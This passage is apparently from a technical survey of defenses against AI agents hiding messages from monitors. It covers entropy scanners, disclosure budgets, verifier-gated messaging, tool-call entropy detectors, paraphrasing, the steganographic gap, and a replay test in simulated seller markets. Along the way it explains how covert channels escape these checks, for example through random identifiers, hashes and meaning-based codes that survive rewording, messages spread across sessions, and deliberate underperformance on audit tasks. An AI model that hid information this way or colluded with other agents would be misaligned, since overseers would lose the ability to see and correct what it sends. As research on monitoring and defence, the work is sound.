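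A scanner can also overestimate how much data an agent could hide in a file's hash. A SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits, which could hold up to 256 bits, but a scanner that mistook it for base64 would count 384 bits. Anyone with the file can recompute its hash, so once the file is fixed, an agent that reports the correct hash can't hide a message in it.

Scanners that search for leaked credentials face a similar problem, and researchers have tested them much more thoroughly. Basak, Cox and colleagues ran nine third-party scanners on 818 software repositories for *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023). For five of the scanners, fewer than 7 percent of the alerts were real secrets. Gitleaks found the most secrets, 88 percent of them, but more than half of its alerts were false.

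Random-looking identifiers caused many of the errors. The study's reference collection included 66,690 miscellaneous strings, such as the hashes that identify versions of a program, and over 99 percent of them were harmless. Entropy scores did not separate them well from real secrets. One scanner gave the phrase "ThisIsAReallyLongString" a slightly higher score than a string of jumbled letters and digits.

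The score is misleading partly because scanners calculate it from how often each character appears in the string. A string of n characters can't score above log₂ n bits per character. Sixteen random base64 characters therefore score at most 4 bits each, although each could hold 6. Metere's rule of counting 6 bits per character avoids this underestimate, but it counts legitimate and hidden data the same way.

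Newer scanners reduce false alarms with rules that recognize harmless strings. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) combines such rules with an entropy score to search live web traffic for exposed credentials. It found 79.8 percent of the 198 values in a benchmark drawn from real web applications, and 86.8 percent of its alerts were correct. Gorijala made both the scanner and the benchmark, and 40 of the values were identifiers that aren't secret by themselves.

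These rules ignore certain hashes, as well as hexadecimal strings with no mention of cryptography nearby. This makes sense for finding credentials that someone exposed by accident, but an egress monitor that copied the rules would exempt the kind of text in which a hidden message is hardest to recognize.

False-positive rates also depend heavily on the traffic. Of the scanners Mishra compared, only Mishra's own raised false alarms on artificial examples. It raised 17, and the examples included many bare base64 strings, which its entropy check tended to flag. On real code from three projects by other developers, it gave the fewest alerts, with 10 compared with 12 and 27 for the others. A platform would therefore have to measure a monitor's false alarms on its own agents' messages before enforcing a budget.

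If the platform generates and logs the random identifiers itself, the monitor could exempt any identifier that matches one issued for that message and count all others in full.

### Limits on what the agent can choose

A budget doesn't have to depend on how random a message looks. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about private documents with help from a cloud model. Its ledger counts each answer against the budget in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), measured relative to a public reference. The typical answer used 10 nats, and two-thirds used 16 or less, so a limit of 16 nats hardly affected the quality of the answers.

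The researchers also planted a secret code in the documents and asked 48 questions meant to extract it. The system revealed the code in 46 answers without a budget and in none with a budget of 16 nats. But 16 nats are about 23 bits, so each answer could still contain a short secret. The system is also less suitable for long answers, because step-by-step solutions to math problems used 52 to 72 nats on average.

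*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) restricts the agent's choices more directly. A small program, the verifier, admits a message to the shared conversation only if it follows a fixed format and comes with evidence that the sender produced it according to the rules. The rules standardize details such as the order of tool calls and the precision of numbers. They also require random values to come from a public source, so an agent can't draw repeatedly and choose which value to use.

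Tailor proved that the leakage is at most what the agent can convey through content the rules allow, plus an explicit budget for channels the verifier doesn't fully close, such as timing. The proof holds only if that budget covers everything those channels can carry.

Standard formatting doesn't remove meaningful choices. If the rules permit eight equally good plans and the agent may pick any of them, its choice can convey log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The verifier can close this channel only by also prescribing how to choose among the plans, which makes the agent less useful.

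In Tailor's strictest tests, a program trained to recover the hidden information did no better than guessing. But with a full proof for every message, a typical turn took 27.5 seconds. When the system proved only a sample of turns, the rest took about a third of a millisecond each, but without the same guarantee. As with Metere's monitor, the results come from the system's designer.

### Measuring the entropy of tool calls

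Agents also send data when they call tools, for example to search a database or submit a form. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, which Mohamed Ghanem submitted in August 2026, proposes a detector that measures the entropy of these calls' arguments (the values an agent passes to a tool) and of the order in which the agent uses its tools.

For example, if agents almost always ask a search tool for ten results, the entropy of that argument is close to zero. If one agent began to use 16 different numbers equally often, the entropy would rise to 4 bits, which would be easy to notice. A covert channel is much harder to detect in an argument that normally contains a new random identifier, because the entropy is already high.

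Ghanem's detector combines tool-call entropy with four other signals, including message timing and statistical links between agents' messages and later outcomes. It sets its alarm threshold from the scores of agents known not to be colluding. For a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the threshold is the value that only 1 percent of those scores exceed.

The paper labels its experimental results as placeholders, so there is no evidence yet of how well the detector works. It does derive a limit from Cachin's measure. If α is the false-positive rate and ε is the relative entropy in nats between innocent and altered behavior, then

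detection rate ≤ α + √(ε/2)

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and ε = 0.005, no detector can catch more than 5.1 percent of cases. If the auditor sees only half of the colluding agents' messages, and the messages are independent, the limit falls to about 3.6 percent.

The limit applies to everything the auditor considers in one decision. Combining 100 independent observations like the first would raise ε to 0.5 and the limit to about 50 percent, although a real detector might do much worse. Ghanem warns that agents could spread a message across many sessions to exploit monitors that start afresh each time. Keeping records across sessions would help, provided the agents leave at least small statistical traces.

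A tool that accepts only a few fixed values gives an agent much less room to hide a message than one that accepts free text. A platform can restrict tool inputs this way without waiting for a working detector.

### Controls already in use

Several companies offer or use related controls, but most of them solve a different problem. *What Is the Best Way to Prevent an AI Assistant From Making Unauthorized Outbound Connections?* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a gateway that checks every outgoing connection against a list of rules. The agent runs in an isolated container and can reach the network only through the gateway. The gateway controls where the agent can connect, but a permitted connection could still carry hidden data.

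Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a limit on the total volume of outgoing data, which the company introduced in 2025 to protect its models' weights. The limit doesn't depend on recognizing hidden messages, so it also covers perfectly disguised ones, but it offers little protection for a secret as short as an encryption key.

A product rule in Waxell's *Output Egress Format Policy* is closer to Metere's text scanner. The rule searches an agent's final output for large base64 strings, invisible characters and links to unapproved sites. It relies on most legitimate output being plain text, which is a reasonable assumption for a chatbot but less so for an agent that exchanges files and identifiers with other programs.

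Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes a system that restricts an agent's actions based on the labels of what it has read, without judging the content. In the paper's example, an attacker posts a request in a public software project, hoping that an agent will copy data from a private project into it. The system labels the request "untrusted" and the data "private". Once an agent has read both, a rule forbids it to post in public.

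The rule would stop a hidden message as well as an obvious one, because the agent can't post anything there. It would also block innocent replies. A hospital could apply a similar rule to its agent and keep the log where only authorized staff can read it. But the rule wouldn't work for an agent whose job is to answer outsiders using private records.

Tests on agents also suggest that output alone may not be enough to detect a leak. *MIRAGE* compared two kinds of monitor on 126 scenarios in which agents might leak data, scoring each by the chance that it would rank a random leak as more suspicious than a random innocent case. The monitor that examined only output scored 0.518, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. One that also examined the model's internal activity scored 0.918.

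The second monitor requires access to the model's internals. When models encoded data for innocent reasons, its false-positive rate ranged from zero on one model to 100 percent on another, so a platform couldn't safely use it on a new model without retesting it.

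## Rewording messages as a filter and as a test

Standardizing the spacing, punctuation and characters of a message still leaves an agent free to choose its words. An agent that can write either "big" or "large" can convey one bit with that choice, and a long report contains hundreds of similar choices. Paraphrasing removes this freedom by having a second language model rewrite each message before the recipient sees it, keeping the meaning and discarding the wording.

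### What gets through a paraphraser

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, studied paraphrasing as a defense against models that hide reasoning steps in the chain of thought. They suggested paraphrasing a long chain of thought at several points, so that a hidden step would disappear before the model could use it.

The paraphraser has to be a weaker model that the developer trusts. It must write well enough to preserve a good answer but be unable to read a hidden message and pass it on. In most of the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the answers and GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased them.

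Language models of the time were poor at steganography, so Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs to do the hiding. In each trial, one program hid a random message of n bits in an answer, the paraphraser rewrote the answer, and another program tried to recover the message. If the whole message came back correctly in a fraction f of the trials, they estimated the capacity as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)]

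For example, if the receiver recovers a 6-bit message 20 percent of the time, the capacity is about 0.5 bits per answer. Guessing succeeds once in 64 tries and gives a capacity of zero. The formula assumes that a failed trial gives the receiver no information, so it can underestimate the leak.

Before paraphrasing, some of the programs hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Afterward, almost all of them got fewer than 2 bits per answer through, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Better schemes than the ones Roger and Greenblatt built might get more through. Answers to general questions from Llama 2, one of the models they used, had an average entropy of 783 bits, which left a more skillful sender room to hide much more.

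Paraphrasing hardly affected the quality of answers to math questions, but it lowered GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores on general instructions by 8 percent. With GPT-4, it added 5 percent to the cost, at October 2023 prices, and about 50 percent to the waiting time.

Mathew and colleagues later found that some hidden signals survive paraphrasing, as Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*.

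Developers also use paraphrasing to test whether a model's reasoning contains a code. They paraphrase the model's reasoning on problems it solved, then train two copies of an earlier version of the model, one on the original text and one on the paraphrases. If the copies do equally well, the original wording probably contained nothing essential.

Anthropic used this test on Claude Mythos Preview, the model described in its *System Card* (2026). According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, training on either the original or the paraphrased reasoning produced a model that solved about 86 percent of math problems on the first try. With empty reasoning, the figure fell to 16 percent. The summary concludes that people can understand most of the information in the model's reasoning.

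Anwar and colleagues object that equal scores mean little unless the paraphraser removes codes. If a code survived the rewriting, both copies could learn it and score equally well. Unequal scores would also be ambiguous, because the paraphraser might have damaged honest reasoning.

### The steganographic gap

In February 2026 Anwar and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't depend on how a message looks. It compares two agents of similar ability, a receiver that knows the code and a sentinel that doesn't. An auditor gives both the same task, with and without the message, and scores their answers. If U is the best average score an agent can reach, the information it can use is its gain from seeing the message:

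I = U(with the message) − U(without it)

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains:

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

Dividing Δ by the receiver's gain gives the normalized gap, which is the share of the message's usefulness that only the receiver gets.

Anwar and colleagues trained models to keep track of a coin through a series of flips while using code words for heads and tails. The model with the largest set of code words gained 52 percentage points of accuracy from reading its own reasoning. A sentinel model that knew half of the code words gained 37 points from the same text, so the gap is 15 points and the normalized gap is 15/52, or 0.29. When the sentinel knew none of the code words, the normalized gap was 0.92.

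Unlike Cachin's measure, the steganographic gap doesn't require knowing the cover distribution, which nobody knows for a language model's reasoning. The gap can be large even for a perfectly hidden message, because it measures how much the message helps the receiver with the task. A single decisive bit can therefore produce a wide gap, and a long message produces none if it is useless for the task. This matches the argument in the note on strategic confinement by Schroeder de Witt, who is also an author of this paper.

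The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Anwar and colleagues put the words of some math solutions into a simple cipher that left the numbers readable. The sentinel could still use the numbers to find the answers, so the gap was close to zero. The researchers also inserted remarks about being in an evaluation into some of the solutions. When the task was to detect these remarks, the gap grew sharply as they enciphered more words.

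The measure also distinguishes a private code from a signal anyone can read. In another experiment, a model learned to summarize loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality. An untrained model could predict the loan decision from the summaries just as well, so there was no positive gap.

A positive gap doesn't prove that anyone hid a message on purpose, because the sentinel may be less capable than the receiver. The auditor also has to choose a task related to the secret and know the correct answers. A receiver can escape detection by deliberately doing badly on the task, or by acting on the message only after the test is over.

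Most importantly, the auditor needs access to a receiver that knows the code. This is easy when a model writes reasoning for itself, the case Anwar and colleagues studied. In the hospital log, only someone with the key gains anything from the encrypted identifiers, so an auditor without access to the accomplice could not measure a gap.

### A mild and a strong paraphraser

Anwar and colleagues then tested whether paraphrasing removes hidden signals. They used another set of loan applications, in which the applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, always determined the correct decision. Decisions based on the finances alone were correct only about 70 percent of the time.

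For each of six channels, the researchers trained a model to write a summary that conveyed the nationality without stating it and, separately, to decide the application from such a summary. Before any paraphrasing, the model made the correct decision every time.

A paraphraser then rewrote 1,000 new summaries for each channel, using two prompts. Anwar and colleagues adapted the mild prompt from an earlier test of mathematical reasoning. It instructed the paraphraser to use a consistent style and keep all details. The strong prompt instructed it to disrupt every possible channel, including formatting, word choice and sentence structure, while preserving the meaning.

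| What conveyed the nationality | Correct decisions after mild rewording | Correct decisions after strong rewording | Gap before rewording | Gap after strong rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | 100% | 61% | 52 points | 13 points |
| Style of lists | 96% | 74% | 34 points | 8 points |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 28 points | −32 points |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% | 27 points | −21 points |
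| Neutral summary or one with invented risks | 100% | 95% | 48 points | 42 points |
| Favorable or unfavorable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 28 points | 30 points |

The mild prompt fully disrupted only the choice between active and passive sentences. It often left even the capitalization of headings unchanged. The strong prompt greatly weakened the four channels that used formatting or wording. It had little effect on the two that used meaning, which is unavoidable because a paraphraser that preserves the meaning also preserves any message encoded in it.

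The nationality is only one bit in each summary, so its survival is consistent with Roger and Greenblatt's finding that each answer almost always carried less than 2 bits. Even a limit that low can be too high when one bit is enough to determine the decision.

Where the gap is negative, the trained model did worse than the sentinel, which had learned to judge ordinary summaries. The trained model had come to rely on a signal that the paraphraser removed or garbled. Some of the positive gaps are too large. The sentinel was right about only 48 percent of the summaries with coded headings, partly because they looked unlike the ones it had learned from. When it rewrote them in its own style before judging them, its accuracy rose to 65 percent, which would narrow the original gap from 52 points to about 35.

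The strong prompt also damaged honest content. Anwar and colleagues had a language model compare 100 summaries from each channel with their paraphrases. The model judged that the mild prompt preserved the content in 97 percent of cases and the strong prompt in 84 percent. In the worst channel, the strong prompt damaged 24 percent of the summaries. The same model had written the paraphrases, so it may have overlooked some of its own errors.

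Some of the errors were serious. One paraphrase turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount, and another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half". To see whether these errors affected decisions, the researchers gave the sentinel 2,000 summaries that contained no hidden signal. After strong rewording, the sentinel's accuracy fell from 67 to 59 percent on applications that deserved rejection and rose from 71 to 74 percent on those that deserved acceptance. The paraphraser had blurred or dropped details that counted against the applicants.

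These experiments show that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The researchers taught the models clear, simple codes, and codes that develop on their own might be messier and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also give a writer more choice about what to mention than mathematical solutions do.

A better-trained paraphraser might avoid some of this trade-off. In the coin-flip experiment, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small model for paraphrases that narrowed the gap without changing the receiver's answers. The model nearly eliminated the gap by making the reasoning useful to the sentinel as well. This is better for an auditor than destroying the message, because a monitor can then read the message. But the training required a receiver that already knew the code.

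### Why a random value has no paraphrase

Paraphrasing works because a language offers many ways to say the same thing. If Z is a message and M is its meaning, the entropy of the message has two parts:

H(Z) = H(M) + H(Z | M)

The second part is the freedom to choose the wording once the meaning is fixed, and an ideal paraphraser removes all of it. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives a short proof that at most H(M) bits of hidden information can survive such paraphrasing.

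Suppose a message refers to an existing patient record by its version 4 UUID. Any other UUID would refer to a different record or to none, so no other value has the same meaning. H(Z | M) is therefore zero, and all 122 bits are part of the meaning. A paraphraser that copies the UUID correctly also copies anything an agent hid in it when creating the record. At 3 bits per kilobyte, paraphrased prose would need about 40 kilobytes to convey 122 bits.

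If the paraphraser changes even one digit, the reference breaks. The paraphraser could standardize the hyphens and capital letters, as canonicalization does, but that leaves the digits unchanged. A file's hash also has only one correct value, so rewording would break a correct hash and couldn't fix a wrong one.

Roger and Greenblatt foresaw this difficulty. They wrote that a paraphraser might suspect that a large prime number in a cryptographic program contains a message, but be unable to generate another suitable prime. They proposed penalizing a model that doesn't take its primes from a common cryptographic library. This removes most of the model's choice over a constant that many programs can share, but it doesn't work for a nonce or an identifier, which has to be new each time.

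In a milder version of the problem, some of the programs in their experiments hid 30-bit messages as made-up acronyms or names, which the paraphraser couldn't always tell from real ones. If a paraphraser recognizes 90 percent of such strings and leaves the rest alone, an average of 3 bits per answer still gets through. Roger and Greenblatt added a second model to penalize suspicious answers, but a sender that avoided such answers still conveyed about 2 bits on average. An agent's identifiers would be harder to screen this way, because identifiers with no hidden message look just as strange.

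A platform can filter random values by replacing or recomputing them, much as it filters text by paraphrasing. A new identifier only has to differ from all the others, so the platform can substitute one from a proper random generator, which removes all 122 bits the agent could have chosen. The paraphrasing model shouldn't generate the replacement, because language models write biased random strings. The platform can recompute a hash from the file. A reverse firewall does something similar for certain cryptographic messages, but it can't replace the nonce in an ordinary ECDSA signature.

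Replacement works only if nothing else depends on the original value, and such dependencies are easy to overlook. One of Cisco's firewalls replaces the initial sequence numbers of TCP connections so that attackers can't predict them. Cisco's *Disable TCP sequence randomization* warns that this breaks the MD5 checksum some routers use to protect the connections over which they exchange routes. The replacement also interferes with selective acknowledgment, which lets a receiver report what data has arrived beyond a gap so that the sender resends only what is missing.

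*Revealing Middlebox Interference with Tracebox* (Detal, Hesmans and colleagues, 2013) identified the cause of the second problem. The researchers sent test packets from 72 computers on a research network. Two of the computers were behind devices that always changed the main sequence number but not the copies of it in the selective acknowledgments.

Suppose such a device adds 1,000 to every number. A computer sends bytes 42, 43 and 44, which the device renumbers as 1,042, 1,043 and 1,044, and the middle one gets lost. The server's reply requests byte 1,043 and acknowledges byte 1,044. The device changes the first number back to 43 but leaves the second alone, so the reply acknowledges a byte that the computer never sent. With a large offset, Linux computers waited for a timer to run out instead of resending the missing data immediately. In a small controlled test, Detal and colleagues measured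 performance drops of up to 50 percent.

An agent's identifiers can be copied to many more places than a sequence number, including other agents' notes and computers that the platform doesn't control. The platform can avoid this problem by issuing the identifiers itself.

### Rewording a copy to test the recipient

An auditor who rewords only a stored copy of a message can't break anything. In October 2026 Denamganaï published a test based on this idea. If a message's wording contains a code, the intended partner should react to the exact words, while an uninvolved agent should react only to the meaning.

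The auditor takes the recorded prompt in which the partner received the message and runs it again several times, with the original message and with a paraphrase. The auditor then repeats this with an outsider, which is a fresh copy of the same model with the same role and public information but without the partner's private instructions and notes. The change in each agent's behavior is the total variation distance between its actions p with the original message and its actions q with the paraphrase:

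TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Suppose a seller keeps its price in four of five runs and lowers it in the other. With the reworded message, it keeps the price in one run and lowers it in four. The distance is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. Because an agent's answers also vary by chance, the test subtracts the distance between two sets of runs with the same original message. The score is the partner's result minus the outsider's.

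Denamganaï tried the test in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek v4-flash. Each market lasted ten hours, and every hour a seller could send one message to the other sellers. The test focused on two of the sellers. In the markets with a code, the first letter of one seller's message signaled whether the other should keep or lower its price. A script wrote the sender's messages.

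Each of the five conditions had ten markets. The test examined 40 messages per condition, except in the last condition, where it examined 40 for each kind of hour. Two monitors, both based on Claude Haiku 5.5, checked the same markets for collusion. One received only the scripted seller's messages, and the other received every seller's.

| Condition | Score (95% interval) | Markets flagged, one seller's messages | Markets flagged, all sellers' messages |
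|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) when they agreed; 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) when they conflicted | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

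Scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.59 with a code and from −0.10 to −0.01 without one. The difference came from changes in the partner's behavior. In an earlier run with a code, rewording the messages changed the partner's behavior by 0.62 and the outsider's by 0.00.

The score could also be low because the outsider ignored all messages, so Denamganaï checked whether it reacted to their meaning. When the seller openly stated its intention, the outsider reacted slightly, by 0.05, with an interval that barely excluded zero. A second way of classifying its actions showed a clearer reaction, of 0.14.

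Both monitors failed. The one that read a single seller's messages answered "no" in all 50 markets. It could not have distinguished the markets with a code from those with only a shared reward, because the same script wrote the messages in both, but it also missed the openly stated intentions. The monitor that read everything flagged 44 of the 50 markets but never identified the pair. It raised the fewest alarms in the markets with only the code and a shared reward.

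Some of its alarms in the markets without collusion are understandable, because the other sellers talked openly about price floors, which a regulator might well want to know about. But an alarm that goes off in nine of ten markets without a secret code is of little use for finding one.

One advantage of the test over the steganographic gap is that the auditor doesn't have to guess what the secret is about. The gap measures what a receiver can extract when an auditor asks it to, while Denamganaï measured what the partner did in its own work. However, the test needs many replays. Each message took 46 runs, some of them to check reactions to meaning, which is practical for an investigation but probably not for every message on a busy platform.

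The test detects private codes, not collusion in general. It gave no signal when the sellers shared a reward but sent neutral messages. It also can't detect a code that depends on meaning, because the paraphrase preserves meaning. Since it changes only the latest message, it would miss a code spread over earlier ones. If the partner and the outsider share a code through their common training, both would react to the rewording and the score would shrink.

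The experiment covers only an easy case. Denamganaï told the partner to use a simple code that paraphrasing almost always destroyed, and tested one model in one kind of market. Because the sender was scripted, the experiment doesn't show whether an AI agent would invent such a code. The colluders also didn't know about the test or adapt to it. Agents that expected altered messages could defeat it by authenticating the real ones.

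None of the messages contained a random-looking field, but an auditor could try the same comparison on one by replacing an identifier with a fresh one everywhere in a stored prompt. An innocent recipient should behave as it did before, since its task doesn't depend on which random value it receives. If the replacement broke a reference, the partner and the outsider would probably both react, so subtracting one result from the other would cancel much of the effect.

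However, decrypting a real message might require a key and a program, so the replay would have to include the partner's tools. The replay also requires the platform to have recorded the recipient's prompts, so the auditor cannot run it if the person reading the hospital log is an accomplice outside the hospital.
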